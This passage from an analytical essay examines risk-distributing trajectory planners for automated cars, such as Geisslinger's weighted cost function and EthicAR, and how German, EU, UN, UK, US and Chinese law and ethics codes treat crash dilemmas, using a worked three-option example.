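The risk to a person changes along the path, so the planner uses the highest value that *p* × *H* reaches along it. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same possible collision many times.

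### The maximum acceptable risk

The planner sorts the paths into four validity levels. The lowest level contains physically impossible paths. The second contains paths on which the car would hit something if everyone moved as predicted, the third contains paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains valid paths.

Among the paths in the best available level, the planner chooses the one with the lowest cost, *J*. Comfort and progress count only if that level is the valid one:

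- J_total = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility, if there is a valid path
- J_total = J_risk, if there is none

Without a ceiling on risk, an automated car can endanger other people to go faster. Geisslinger simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. With no ceiling, the car overtook, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighed the danger. With a ceiling of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking. This worked only because the planner looked two seconds ahead. When it looked only one second ahead, it could not properly assess the danger before starting to overtake.

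A lower ceiling is not always safer. In Geisslinger's simulations, the total harm from crashes fell from 15.21 with no ceiling to 12.00 with a ceiling of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a ceiling of one in a million. He attributes the increase to the simulated traffic, which doesn't react to the automated car and can run into it if it slows down. A ceiling of zero would be useless even on real roads, because the car could never set off. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

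The ceiling protects people only when an acceptable path exists, and in a crash dilemma none does, so it falls short of a full right not to be exposed to more than a certain risk. It also applies to one manoeuvre at a time. If a thousand cars a year pass the same cyclist at just under the ceiling, she bears almost a thousand times the "acceptable" risk. Taking Hansson's test seriously would mean limiting her total risk over the year, which no single car can calculate.

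### Four ways to score a distribution

The risk cost combines four terms. In the formulas, *n* is the number of road users, and R_i and H_i are the risk and the harm for road user *i*.

- Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) ÷ n
- Equality: J_E = the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of road users
- Worst harm: J_M = (the largest H_i)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + r_nR_n, where each r_i is at least 0 and less than 1

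The total-risk term expresses harm minimisation. Its letter stands for "Bayes", the designers' name for that principle. The exponent γ makes the worst-harm term smaller, because harms are usually much larger numbers than risks. In the version from Geisslinger's dissertation, the whole cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B ÷ n) J_R

The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts. Geisslinger uses three hypothetical choices to defend relying on several principles. In each choice, one principle supports a different option from the other two.

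| Option A | Option B | Prefers A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk | Equality, worst harm |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe | Equality | Total risk, worst harm |
| They are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst harm | Total risk, equality |

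In the second choice, a planner using only the equality term would inflict the greatest possible harm on two people to avoid giving one of them a slight risk of a slight injury. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It shows that a planner can't safely pursue equality without also limiting total risk, though it doesn't show that equality has no value.

The worst-harm term ignores the probability of a collision, so a path with a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible crash scores worse on it than a path certain to cause a slightly less severe one. Leben's maximin algorithm does take account of how likely a collision is, because it compares people's chances of survival.

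The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to create the danger. The software calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, for example, the cyclist counts as responsible for avoiding it. The software also assigns a small amount of responsibility to motor vehicles, because of their mass, and to drivers who could run into the car in front. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values open. They concede Kauppinen's point that the software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. A driver who swerves to avoid something outside the automated car's sensor range could also look responsible.

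Subtracting anything from the cost is hazardous because it can give a person's risk a negative weight, which rewards the car for endangering that person. In the 2022 preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues divided the total-risk term by the number of road users but not the responsibility term. With four road users, the first term gives each person's risk a weight of one quarter. If one of them had a responsibility of one half, the two terms together would give that person's risk a weight of minus one quarter. The dissertation corrects the mistake by dividing both terms by *n*.

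### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their "ethical" planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some based on recordings and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the ethical planner's principles equal weights and left out the responsibility term, because the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

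Most of the risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, while adding little risk for the car. The difference was smaller in the crashes that occurred in the simulation.

For his dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from a survey and also tried each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from crashes. Under the model's definition of harm, one unit is roughly one expected serious injury.

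| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk alone | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality alone | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm alone | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (all three) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

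Even the selfish planner caused much less harm to other people than the standard one, since avoiding a crash also protects whoever the car would have hit. Switching from the selfish to the ethical planner cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half, but increased the harm to the car by 0.51. The harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting one column from another, also rose from 3.16 to 4.23.

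The planner that minimised only total risk did better than the ethical one overall, for the car and for other road users as a whole. It did worse only for pedestrians and cyclists, by 0.08. Nearly all of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore came from counting everybody's risk, and mixing principles added very little. A planner using only the worst-harm term, which is meant to protect the worst-off, caused over three times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the one using only total risk, because it ignores how likely collisions are and so has more of them.

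These differences are based on few crashes, and Geisslinger says the scenarios are more dangerous than real traffic. In a 2023 competition on scenarios from the same collection, the winning planners solved only 36 to 50 per cent of them. According to TUM's announcement of the work, *Autonomous driving* (2023), the researchers had validated the software only in simulations and planned to test it on the road in a research car called EDGAR.

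In most scenarios, the ethical and selfish planners chose nearly the same path. A regulator could hardly tell them apart by watching a single journey, and would have to run thousands of simulations or examine the cost function. In some scenarios, however, the preferred positions under different principles were on average more than ten metres apart after two seconds.

### The three-option example

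To run the planner on the three-option example, we must split each risk of death into the probability of a collision and the probability of dying in it. Suppose each pedestrian has a 0.6 chance of being hit and a 0.5 chance of dying if hit. For the cyclist, these chances are 0.6 and 0.8. The car is certain to hit the barrier if it steers that way, and the occupant then has a 0.55 chance of dying. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives the same risks as before. With γ set to 1, the three terms are as follows.

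| Manoeuvre | Total risk (J_B) | Equality (J_E) | Worst harm (J_M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.155 | 0.197 | 0.50 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 0.130 | 0.247 | 0.80 |
| Steer into the barrier | 0.138 | 0.275 | 0.55 |

All three manoeuvres would exceed any sensible ceiling, so comfort and progress drop out of the calculation. If we leave out responsibility and give each remaining term a weight of 1, the total is 0.85 for braking, 0.96 for the barrier and 1.18 for swerving, so the car brakes.

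Suppose we raise the weight on total risk, w_B, and keep the other two at 1. The formula then gives 0.697 + 0.155w_B for braking and 0.825 + 0.1375w_B for hitting the barrier. The two are equal when w_B is about 7.3, and above that the car hits the barrier. It swerves towards the cyclist only when w_B is above about 29.6. The same formula can therefore put the pedestrians, the occupant or the cyclist in danger, depending on w_B, which we can't determine from crash reports.

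The result also depends on how each risk is split between probability and harm. If each pedestrian had only a 0.3 chance of being hit but was certain to die if hit, the risk would still be 0.30. But the worst harm under braking would rise to 1.0, and with equal weights the car would hit the barrier. It's hard to see why the occupant should face a 0.55 risk of death because of this change, when nobody else's chance of dying has changed. The exponent also affects the result. With the original split and a γ of 10, the car would switch to the barrier at about 4.6 and to swerving at about 10.2.

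Responsibility could make the choice of weights irrelevant. The pedestrians are crossing against the signal, and if the software assigns each of them a responsibility of more than one-sixth, braking has the lowest score on total risk as well as on the other two terms, so the car brakes. An engineer who sets a value that high for jaywalking therefore decides the outcome, perhaps without realizing it.

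### Finding the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend any weights or any value for the ceiling. They use equal weights as an example and write that the final values should come from a "social consensus" of all road users, though they allow that countries or even individuals may want different ones.

For his dissertation, Geisslinger tried to measure people's preferences with an online survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. It had nine questions, each offering two distributions of risk between two anonymous people. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80 per cent chance of harm 0.6 and leaves the second safe. Option B gives the first a 70 per cent chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of harm 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 either way. Option B is more equal, but its worst possible harm is greater, so anyone who chooses A must give worst harm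 more weight than equality. Each answer narrows down the participant's weights, and the software finds the set of weights that best fits all nine answers.

Geisslinger excluded people who answered too fast, which left 247 participants. On average they gave total risk a weight of 53.5 per cent, worst harm 34.7 per cent and equality 11.7 per cent. With these weights, the scores in the three-option example are about 0.28 for braking, 0.30 for the barrier and 0.38 for swerving. The car brakes because that option has the lowest score.

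Some set of weights fitted all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. This is good evidence that the three principles describe how these people thought about the questions. It is weaker evidence of how society thinks about them, because most participants were men, many were in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented.

The averages also hide wide disagreement, with participants' weights for worst harm spanning about 85 percentage points. In the three-option example, someone who gave total risk between 79 and 94 per cent of the weight and split the rest equally would want the car to hit the barrier, while someone who gave it more than 94 per cent would want the car to swerve. A car can act on the average weights, but they don't represent the consensus that the designers asked for.

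### Do the principles belong together?

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the same journal that had published it. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the criticism as being that the planner takes some established ethical principles out of context, and that the principles may directly conflict in some scenarios.

Geisslinger's dissertation partly answers the second point. His three invented choices are cases in which the principles conflict, and he treats such conflicts as the reason for combining the principles. This seems right up to a point, since most people accept several moral principles that can conflict, and weights are one way of deciding between them. But a weighted sum assumes that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another, which someone who believes that people have rights would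 deny.

The complaint about context is stronger, at least for the worst-harm term. Rawls proposed maximin for the basic institutions of a society, under which people live their whole lives. The planner applies it to a two-second path and ignores how likely the harm is. Geisslinger himself points out that risk differs from money or donated organs because its total depends on the option chosen and because it has two components, probability and harm. He calls the planner a first suggestion and not a complete solution.

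His reasons for leaving out lotteries are less convincing. He argues that a planner looks for the best path, and that a random choice would sometimes reject it, which would be hard to justify. Defenders of lotteries would reply that when people's claims conflict, there may be no path that is best for everyone. He also thinks the equality term already covers what is fair about a lottery. But in the three-option example, the most equal manoeuvre still gives each pedestrian a risk of 0.30 and the cyclist none, while the equal-risk lottery described earlier gives everyone 0.144. A better objection would be the practical one that a car that plans ten times a second would have to store the result of the draw and stick to it, or it might veer from one option to another.

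### Whose estimate of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the planner estimates risk only from the automated car's side. They point out that two road users may differ in how certain each is about what the other will do, as well as in how badly a collision would injure them. A driver whose blind spot hides an automated car can't prepare for it to cut in, even if the car's software has calculated that there is plenty of room.

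They write that Geisslinger and colleagues don't account for differences in uncertainty or injury. This criticism is fair about uncertainty but seems wrong about injury, since the harm model gives very different values to a pedestrian and a driver in the same collision.

Their own planner calculates an egoistic cost from the car's risks and an altruistic cost from everyone else's. To estimate the latter, the car has to judge how predictable its own movements are to other people. The collective cost is the average of the two:

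J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) ÷ 2

Both costs are sums of risks divided by the same number of other road users, so the path with the lowest collective cost is the one with the lowest total risk. "Collective" planning therefore minimises harm, with a better account of what other people can see. It has no separate term for equality or for the worst-off.

As the first section reported, the main result was a modest increase in the car's own risk and a mostly larger reduction in everyone else's. The altruistic planner, which ignored the car's own risk, did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. The collective planner did at least as well as the egoistic one on every measure of overall risk. Its behaviour also depended on how well other drivers could predict it. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they were fairly certain what it would do,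 and waited for a larger gap when they were not.

Accounting for other people's uncertainty makes sense, because a driver who expects a car to merge can more easily avoid it. But the simulation could not show how many crashes this prevents, because the other vehicles did not react to the car. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels, and 547 of the 683 scenarios were variants of the same T-junction.

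### Learning to keep within a risk budget

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, apply the same idea of risk to software that learns to drive through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually learns to choose those that bring the most reward. Their system, EthicAR, is rewarded for ordinary driving goals such as efficiency and penalized for ethical risk. The penalty is based on the formulation of Geisslinger and colleagues, which combines the probability of a collision with its severity for the car and for others.

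The training looks for the driving policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) whose expected cost D(π) stays within a budget η:

maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

To enforce the budget, the training algorithm subtracts a penalty, λ × (D(π) − η), from the reward. It raises λ while the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it when the policy is below the budget. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the algorithm replays them more often than ordinary driving. The trained policy chooses a position in the lane and a target speed, and conventional control software steers the car there. Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while driving well.

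With this method, training finds the value of λ, so nobody has to decide how much progress is worth a given risk, but somebody still has to choose the risk budget. The budget limits the policy's average risk, so a policy could stay within it by driving very safely most of the time and putting a few people in serious danger. A maximum acceptable risk for each manoeuvre would give those people more protection.

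The training also made pedestrians and cyclists easier to predict than they are. EthicAR used a neural network to predict other vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists it took their actual future movements from the recordings and added random errors. No car on a real street has that information, and the ethical cost is mainly supposed to protect these people.

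## What traffic law and official ethics codes require

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights in their planner to a "social consensus", and a legislature could turn that consensus into law. So far, legislators have mostly prohibited a few particular choices instead. Germany has gone furthest in regulating crash dilemmas, and its rules draw heavily on a court case about aircraft.

### The hijacked aircraft

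A German law that took effect in 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One reason was that the constitution does not let the federal government use military weapons in such an emergency. The other concerned the innocent people on board, and German lawyers now apply that reasoning to cars.

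The constitution makes human dignity inviolable, which the court takes to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Hijackers have already taken away the passengers' control over their own lives. A state that shoots down the plane then decides by itself that these people will die, and so denies them the value that every human being has. The court rejected five arguments for allowing it:

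- The passengers will die anyway. The court answered that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left, and that officials on the ground can rarely be sure the passengers are doomed.
- The passengers accepted the risk when they boarded. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. This treats people as things.
- Citizens must give up their lives for the community if necessary. The court left open whether such a duty exists, because a hijacking does not threaten the existence of the state.
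- The state must protect the people on the ground. The court agreed, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The court wrote that the passengers would be "killed as a means to save others". Thomson's test implies that they would not be, because shooting down the plane would save just as many people if the passengers were not on board. The judgment therefore relies on an idea broader than the means principle, namely that the state may not dispose of innocent people's lives to benefit others.

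The court reasoned differently about a plane that carries only the attackers. It found that shooting the plane down would not violate their dignity or right to life, although the limits on using military weapons made the power void in that case too. The attackers have chosen to create the danger and can end it by turning away, so the court thought that the state respects them as responsible people by making them bear the consequences. This resembles Kauppinen's argument about liability.

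The judges held only that a law may not authorise the killing in advance. They did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. This distinction matters for cars because programmers must also write the software's instructions in advance.

### The Ethics Commission's rules

The German transport minister's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving first met in September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired the commission, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules, four of which deal directly with crash dilemmas.

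| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| 5 | Manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place. |
| 7 | If a crash is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. |
| 8 | Nobody can standardise a choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. |
| 9 | The car may not distinguish people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It may not offset victims against one another, but programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Those who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who are not involved. |

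The members recognised that even Rule 7 has exceptions. Hitting a road tanker counts as property damage, but the resulting spill could injure more people than the avoided crash would have. They adopted the rule anyway because a car can follow it with present technology and it gives the right answer in most cases.

The Commission's members also worried about the freedom of the person in the car. They imagined a driver on a hillside road who must either go over a cliff or endanger children playing ahead. If a programmer makes this choice, even correctly, the driver no longer decides whether to risk his own life. Millar makes a similar complaint about paternalism. But the members did not adopt his solution of personal settings, and in their report they also warned against the state prescribing a "correct" answer.

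### Offsetting victims and reducing injuries

Rule 9 seems to contradict itself, because a car that steers towards one person to avoid hitting two reduces the expected number of injuries by offsetting one victim against two.

The Ethics Commission offers a partial explanation based on what people could accept in advance. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be hurt, so software that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest at that point, including the eventual victims'. The members compare this to compulsory vaccination, which reduces everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand.

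This works for better brakes but is much less convincing for a rule about which people a car should hit. In the three-option example, requiring the car to swerve would roughly triple a keen cyclist's chance of dying while protecting people who never cycle.

The answer also depends on what we compare the rule with. If automated cars got into this emergency less than about a third as often as human drivers, the keen cyclist would be safer among automated cars that swerve than among human drivers who brake. She could still object that automated cars that brake would be safer for her than either. The Commission's condition does not specify which comparison to use.

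The members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They called any killing by an automated vehicle a wrong, "without exception". But they added that a different answer may be right when several people are already in immediate danger and all that matters is how many of them survive. The clearest example is a car that is about to hit three people and can steer to hit only one of them. The members could not agree on how far this exception extends, and recommended further study.

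Eric Hilgendorf, the criminal lawyer who led the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, had already suggested another way to reconcile the two ideas. In his view, saving many people cannot justify killing one, but there are degrees of wrong, and we have a duty to keep the number of deaths as low as possible. The law could therefore require a car to kill fewer people without making any of the deaths lawful. This would put engineers in an awkward position, because the law would require them to design for an outcome it also classifies as a wrong.

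In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) argues that the aircraft ruling is the wrong model. Shooting down a plane almost certainly kills everyone on board, while a car's software usually compares probabilities of avoiding harm. He also suggests that road users form a "hazard community" because they all face similar dangers every day, unlike the passengers in a plane and the spectators in a stadium below. They could therefore agree in advance to protect the larger group.

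The point about probability is persuasive when the risks are small, but in the three-option example swerving would kill about 48 cyclists in every hundred emergencies. The argument from advance agreement may also support a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked planes. Most people are sometimes airline passengers and sometimes part of a crowd, so such a law might have lowered everyone's risk. Anyone who accepts the 2006 ruling therefore needs a further reason to treat roads differently. The best candidate is that road traffic always causes some deaths, so the state cannot avoid distributing danger, whereas it can refuse to shoot down a plane.

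Outside Germany, the main legal limit in Europe is the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Kirchmair thinks the article neither prohibits nor requires saving the larger group. He cites the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, when Russian forces pumped in a gas that endangered both the hostages and their captors. The court found that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. He admits that the precedent is imperfect, because the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered.

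### Can a programmer plead necessity?

According to Rule 8, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Criminal lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act unlawful but spares the person punishment. The defence of necessity, which covers people who cause harm to avert a danger, can be either a justification or an excuse.

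The Ethics Commission cites a case that the German lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. A runaway freight wagon is heading for a crowded passenger train. A railway official switches the wagon onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. But he was asking whether to punish one person after the event. Kirchmair warns that the answer does not settle what a legislature should require of every car beforehand.

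A programmer would struggle to use either form of the necessity defence in Germany. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms, and most German lawyers deny that several lives outweigh one. Section 35 excuses people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone else close to them from immediate danger. That is hard to apply to a programmer who works at a desk, has months to think and does not know who will be in the car.

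Many criminal lawyers explain section 34 as resting on a limited duty of solidarity. People must sometimes put up with a small loss, such as damage to their property, to save someone else from a much greater one, but they do not have to give up their lives. On this view, a car may not mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its occupants, however many there are.

In 2017 the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio looked for guidance in the Anglo-American law of necessity. English judges set its best-known limit in 1884, when they convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murdering a cabin boy to eat him. Santoni de Sio drew several principles from such cases, including a ban on intentional killing outside self-defence and a rule that people's duties, rights and responsibility for the danger limit the use of lethal force. He hoped that people who disagree about moral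 theory could still agree on principles already in the law.

Keeling replied in 2018 that these principles cannot produce the agreement Santoni de Sio wanted, because utilitarians have reason to reject some of them. Keeling proposed a narrower reading of necessity based on Pareto efficiency. An option is Pareto efficient if no alternative would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose one person will die whatever the car does, and a second will die only if it stays on course. The car should swerve, and a utilitarian, a contractualist and a deontologist can all accept this. Keeling's reading is a sensible minimum, but it leaves most dilemmas open. In the three-option example, all three manoeuvres are Pareto efficient, because switching between any two would make somebody worse off.

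A programmer may have a better defence in ordinary product safety. The Ethics Commission compares crash software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable precaution. The comparison fits sensor failures better than it fits a planner that steers towards a cyclist, because that planner is doing what its designers intended. The designers would have to show that the rule itself was reasonable, which raises the dispute about offsetting again. Legislators have given them little help. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, found that the EU's initiatives on automated driving did not yet cover criminal liability.

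### Germany's statute and ordinance

In July 2021 Germany passed an Autonomous Driving Act, which added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act. The section still applies in the version that includes amendments up to May 2026, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), from the federal government's online collection of laws. A car that drives without a human driver must have an accident-avoidance system that

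- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it must damage one or another, and gives human life the highest priority;
- does not weight people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another.

Parliament therefore adopted the Commission's ban on personal distinctions but left out its ban on offsetting victims against one another and its protection for uninvolved people. It also did not require cars to save the larger group. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) concludes that the Act does not handle unavoidable accidents well, and describes it as a cautious first step, mainly for public and commercial vehicles in approved areas. Lütge had served on the Commission.

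The change of wording may affect older people. Rule 9 bans "any distinction" based on age or physical constitution, which could stop a planner from using age even to estimate how dangerous an impact would be. The statute bans only weighting based on such traits, so it probably allows these estimates.

An ordinance of 2022, also on Gesetze im Internet, adds two requirements. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that does not endanger its occupants or anyone else. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not rank the other people's protection below the occupants'. Lawyers call this second requirement the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes manager who suggested in 2016 that the company's cars would save the people inside first.

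German law also limits when a car may break traffic rules. If it can continue only by breaking one, it must stop in the safest place it can find and suggest a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve it remotely. This keeps a human responsible for the decision, but it is too slow for an emergency that lasts two seconds. It could also create a backlog of requests for human attention, like the one that held up Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

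### European and United Nations rules

An expert group chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's designers, wrote the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), with Santoni de Sio as rapporteur. The group declined to give a solution for every dilemma, partly because it may be hard for a car that normally manages risk to detect when a dilemma begins. It recommended that a car's behaviour in a crash should follow from how it distributes risk all the time. The group also thought that cars might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. This is essentially the approach of the risk-distributing planners, and it leaves open the same questions about weights.

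*20 Recommendations* is less strict than German law about traffic rules. It calls them "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves" and recommends that regulators consider when a car may disobey one. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) takes up this recommendation for two cases, speeding and driving onto the pavement. Both can prevent a collision, but a car on the pavement may also endanger people who have good reason to feel safe there.

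EU Regulation 2022/1426 then set binding technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Kirchmair reports that the car must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. It may not weight people by personal characteristics or give people outside the vehicle less protection than those inside, and it should take account of road users' vulnerability. Like the German Act, the regulation has no rule about choosing between a larger and a smaller group, unless "minimise risks" means adding up everybody's risk.

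UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. In December 2021 German authorities used it to approve a Mercedes system, one of the first approvals under the regulation. In an emergency, the car must brake as hard as necessary. Under the original text it may also swerve if the swerve is appropriate, the car stays within its lane markings, and it aims to return to a stable position afterwards. Amendments in 2022 extended the regulation to higher speeds and lane changes. The restrictions on swerving fit the case for braking by default, and they protect people in neighbouring lanes regardless of how many people are ahead.

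### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety standard by requiring the government to write principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

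The standard is demanding in ordinary driving, since careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones. It gives little guidance in a dilemma, because we don't know whom a careful driver would hit once a collision was inevitable. A manufacturer could also meet a standard for total safety while shifting some of the remaining risk onto cyclists, unless the principles prevent it.

In a consultation that began in November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered more specific rules. They asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge forward through a crowd of pedestrians, and whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies. Publication would let people see how a manufacturer had resolved a dilemma, though it would not settle what the right decision was.

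In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on crash dilemmas in the United States. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails, but does not mention dilemmas. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests that the existing duty of care to other road users can fill the gap. On this view, a car that crosses a double yellow line into an empty lane to avoid a cyclist may break the traffic code, but it acts lawfully because it fulfils that duty. This works when one manoeuvre is safe for everyone, but if every manoeuvre endangers someone owed that duty, we still need a way to rank the manoeuvres.

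Approaches to regulation still differed in 2026. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of federal and state rules in the United States, a common approval system in Europe, and central direction with designated pilot zones in China. Hölzer reports that after a serious accident, the Chinese government barred manufacturers from advertising driver assistance as "smart" or "autonomous" driving, to stop them from overstating what their systems can do.

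### The rules applied to the three-option example

The table shows the main consideration for each manoeuvre under each set of rules. UN Regulation 157 would not apply to a road with a pedestrian crossing, so its row shows what would happen if a legislature extended its original rule to such roads.

| Rules | Brake in lane | Swerve towards the cyclist | Steer into the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission | Least objectionable | Offsets one victim against two | Sacrifices the occupant |
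| German Act and ordinance | Allowed, unless it ranks the occupant first | Lowest expected deaths, but endangers the cyclist | Endangers the occupant |
| EU regulation | Highest total risk | Lowest total risk | No risk to pedestrians or cyclist |
| UN Regulation 157, if extended | Required | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Commission's principles favour braking mostly because they weigh against the other two options. Its members reject any duty to sacrifice oneself for others, which counts against steering into the barrier, and the ban on offsetting counts against swerving towards the cyclist. The exception for people already in danger does not justify the swerve, since the cyclist is safe unless the car turns.

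The protection for uninvolved people may not cover the cyclist. The Commission does not define "uninvolved", but the German ordinance lists "other participants in the surrounding traffic" separately from "uninvolved third parties". By that usage, a cyclist in the next lane is a participant, and only someone like Kauppinen's sunbather in the park is uninvolved.

The German statute and ordinance are harder to apply. The general aim of reducing harm favours swerving. But the ordinance requires swerving only when it endangers nobody, and does not state whether a car may swerve in other cases. If it may not, the car has to brake. Yet braking could conflict with the Mercedes rule. A car that chose only between braking and the barrier, minimising weighted deaths, would brake only if it counted its occupant's life for more than 1.13 times anyone else's, which looks like ranking the occupant first.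 A manufacturer could reply that its cars brake in every such emergency, whoever benefits, and so do not rank people.

German law also does not settle whether it matters that the pedestrians are crossing against a red light. The statute seems to allow a car to give their risk less weight, because crossing against a signal is an action, not a personal characteristic. It does not require this reduction or limit its size, even though the size can determine what the car does.

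The EU regulation could support any of the three manoeuvres. Minimising total risk favours the swerve, special concern for vulnerable people favours the barrier, and a manufacturer could defend braking by arguing that other drivers can predict it more easily. An inspector who saw a car make any of these choices would find it hard to prove a violation.

### Rules that software can follow

Human drivers can follow a vague rule, such as a duty to show "appropriate" care, by using their judgement at the time, and a court may later decide whether that judgement was good enough. Software cannot run an instruction to be appropriate, so if the law does not replace the word with quantities, the manufacturer has to do so before the car is sold.

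The ordinance refers to a swerve that does not endanger anyone, but a planner that works from estimates can never put the risk at exactly zero. If "not endangering" means no risk, the ordinance never requires a car to swerve, even into a lane that looks empty. If it means an acceptably low risk, an engineer has to choose a threshold, such as one in a thousand or one in a million. "Reducing harm" is just as vague, because it could refer to deaths, serious injuries or all injuries, and to the most likely outcome or the average of all possible outcomes.

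Kirchmair therefore wants to "put numbers in the law". He and Paulo later wrote that regulation "needs to talk to code". Hölzer complains that their book only hints at how to do this.

Regulators already write numerical rules for preventing crashes. The German ordinance tells a car to keep a calculated time to impact of more than three seconds from anyone who has the right of way, or to justify and document any exception. UN Regulation 157 goes further. In its original version, when a slower vehicle cuts in after giving enough visible warning, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

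v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles in metres per second, 6 m/s² is the braking rate used in the regulation, and 0.35 seconds allows for delay. The rule is specific enough for engineers to program and inspectors to test. For example, if the automated car is 10 metres per second faster, it must avoid the crash whenever it has more than about 1.18 seconds before impact.

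A legislature could write a similar rule for dilemmas. It might forbid a car to leave its lane if doing so would expose anyone outside the car to more than a stated risk of death, or allow this only if it reduces the expected number of deaths by a stated amount. Physics and brake performance can justify the figures in the cut-in formula, but the figures in a dilemma rule would depend on a judgment about how much danger to one person is acceptable for the sake of another. The Ethics Commission could not agree on that in principle, and having to set a precise number would make the disagreement harder to avoid.

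## Why AI principles documents name values without specifying them

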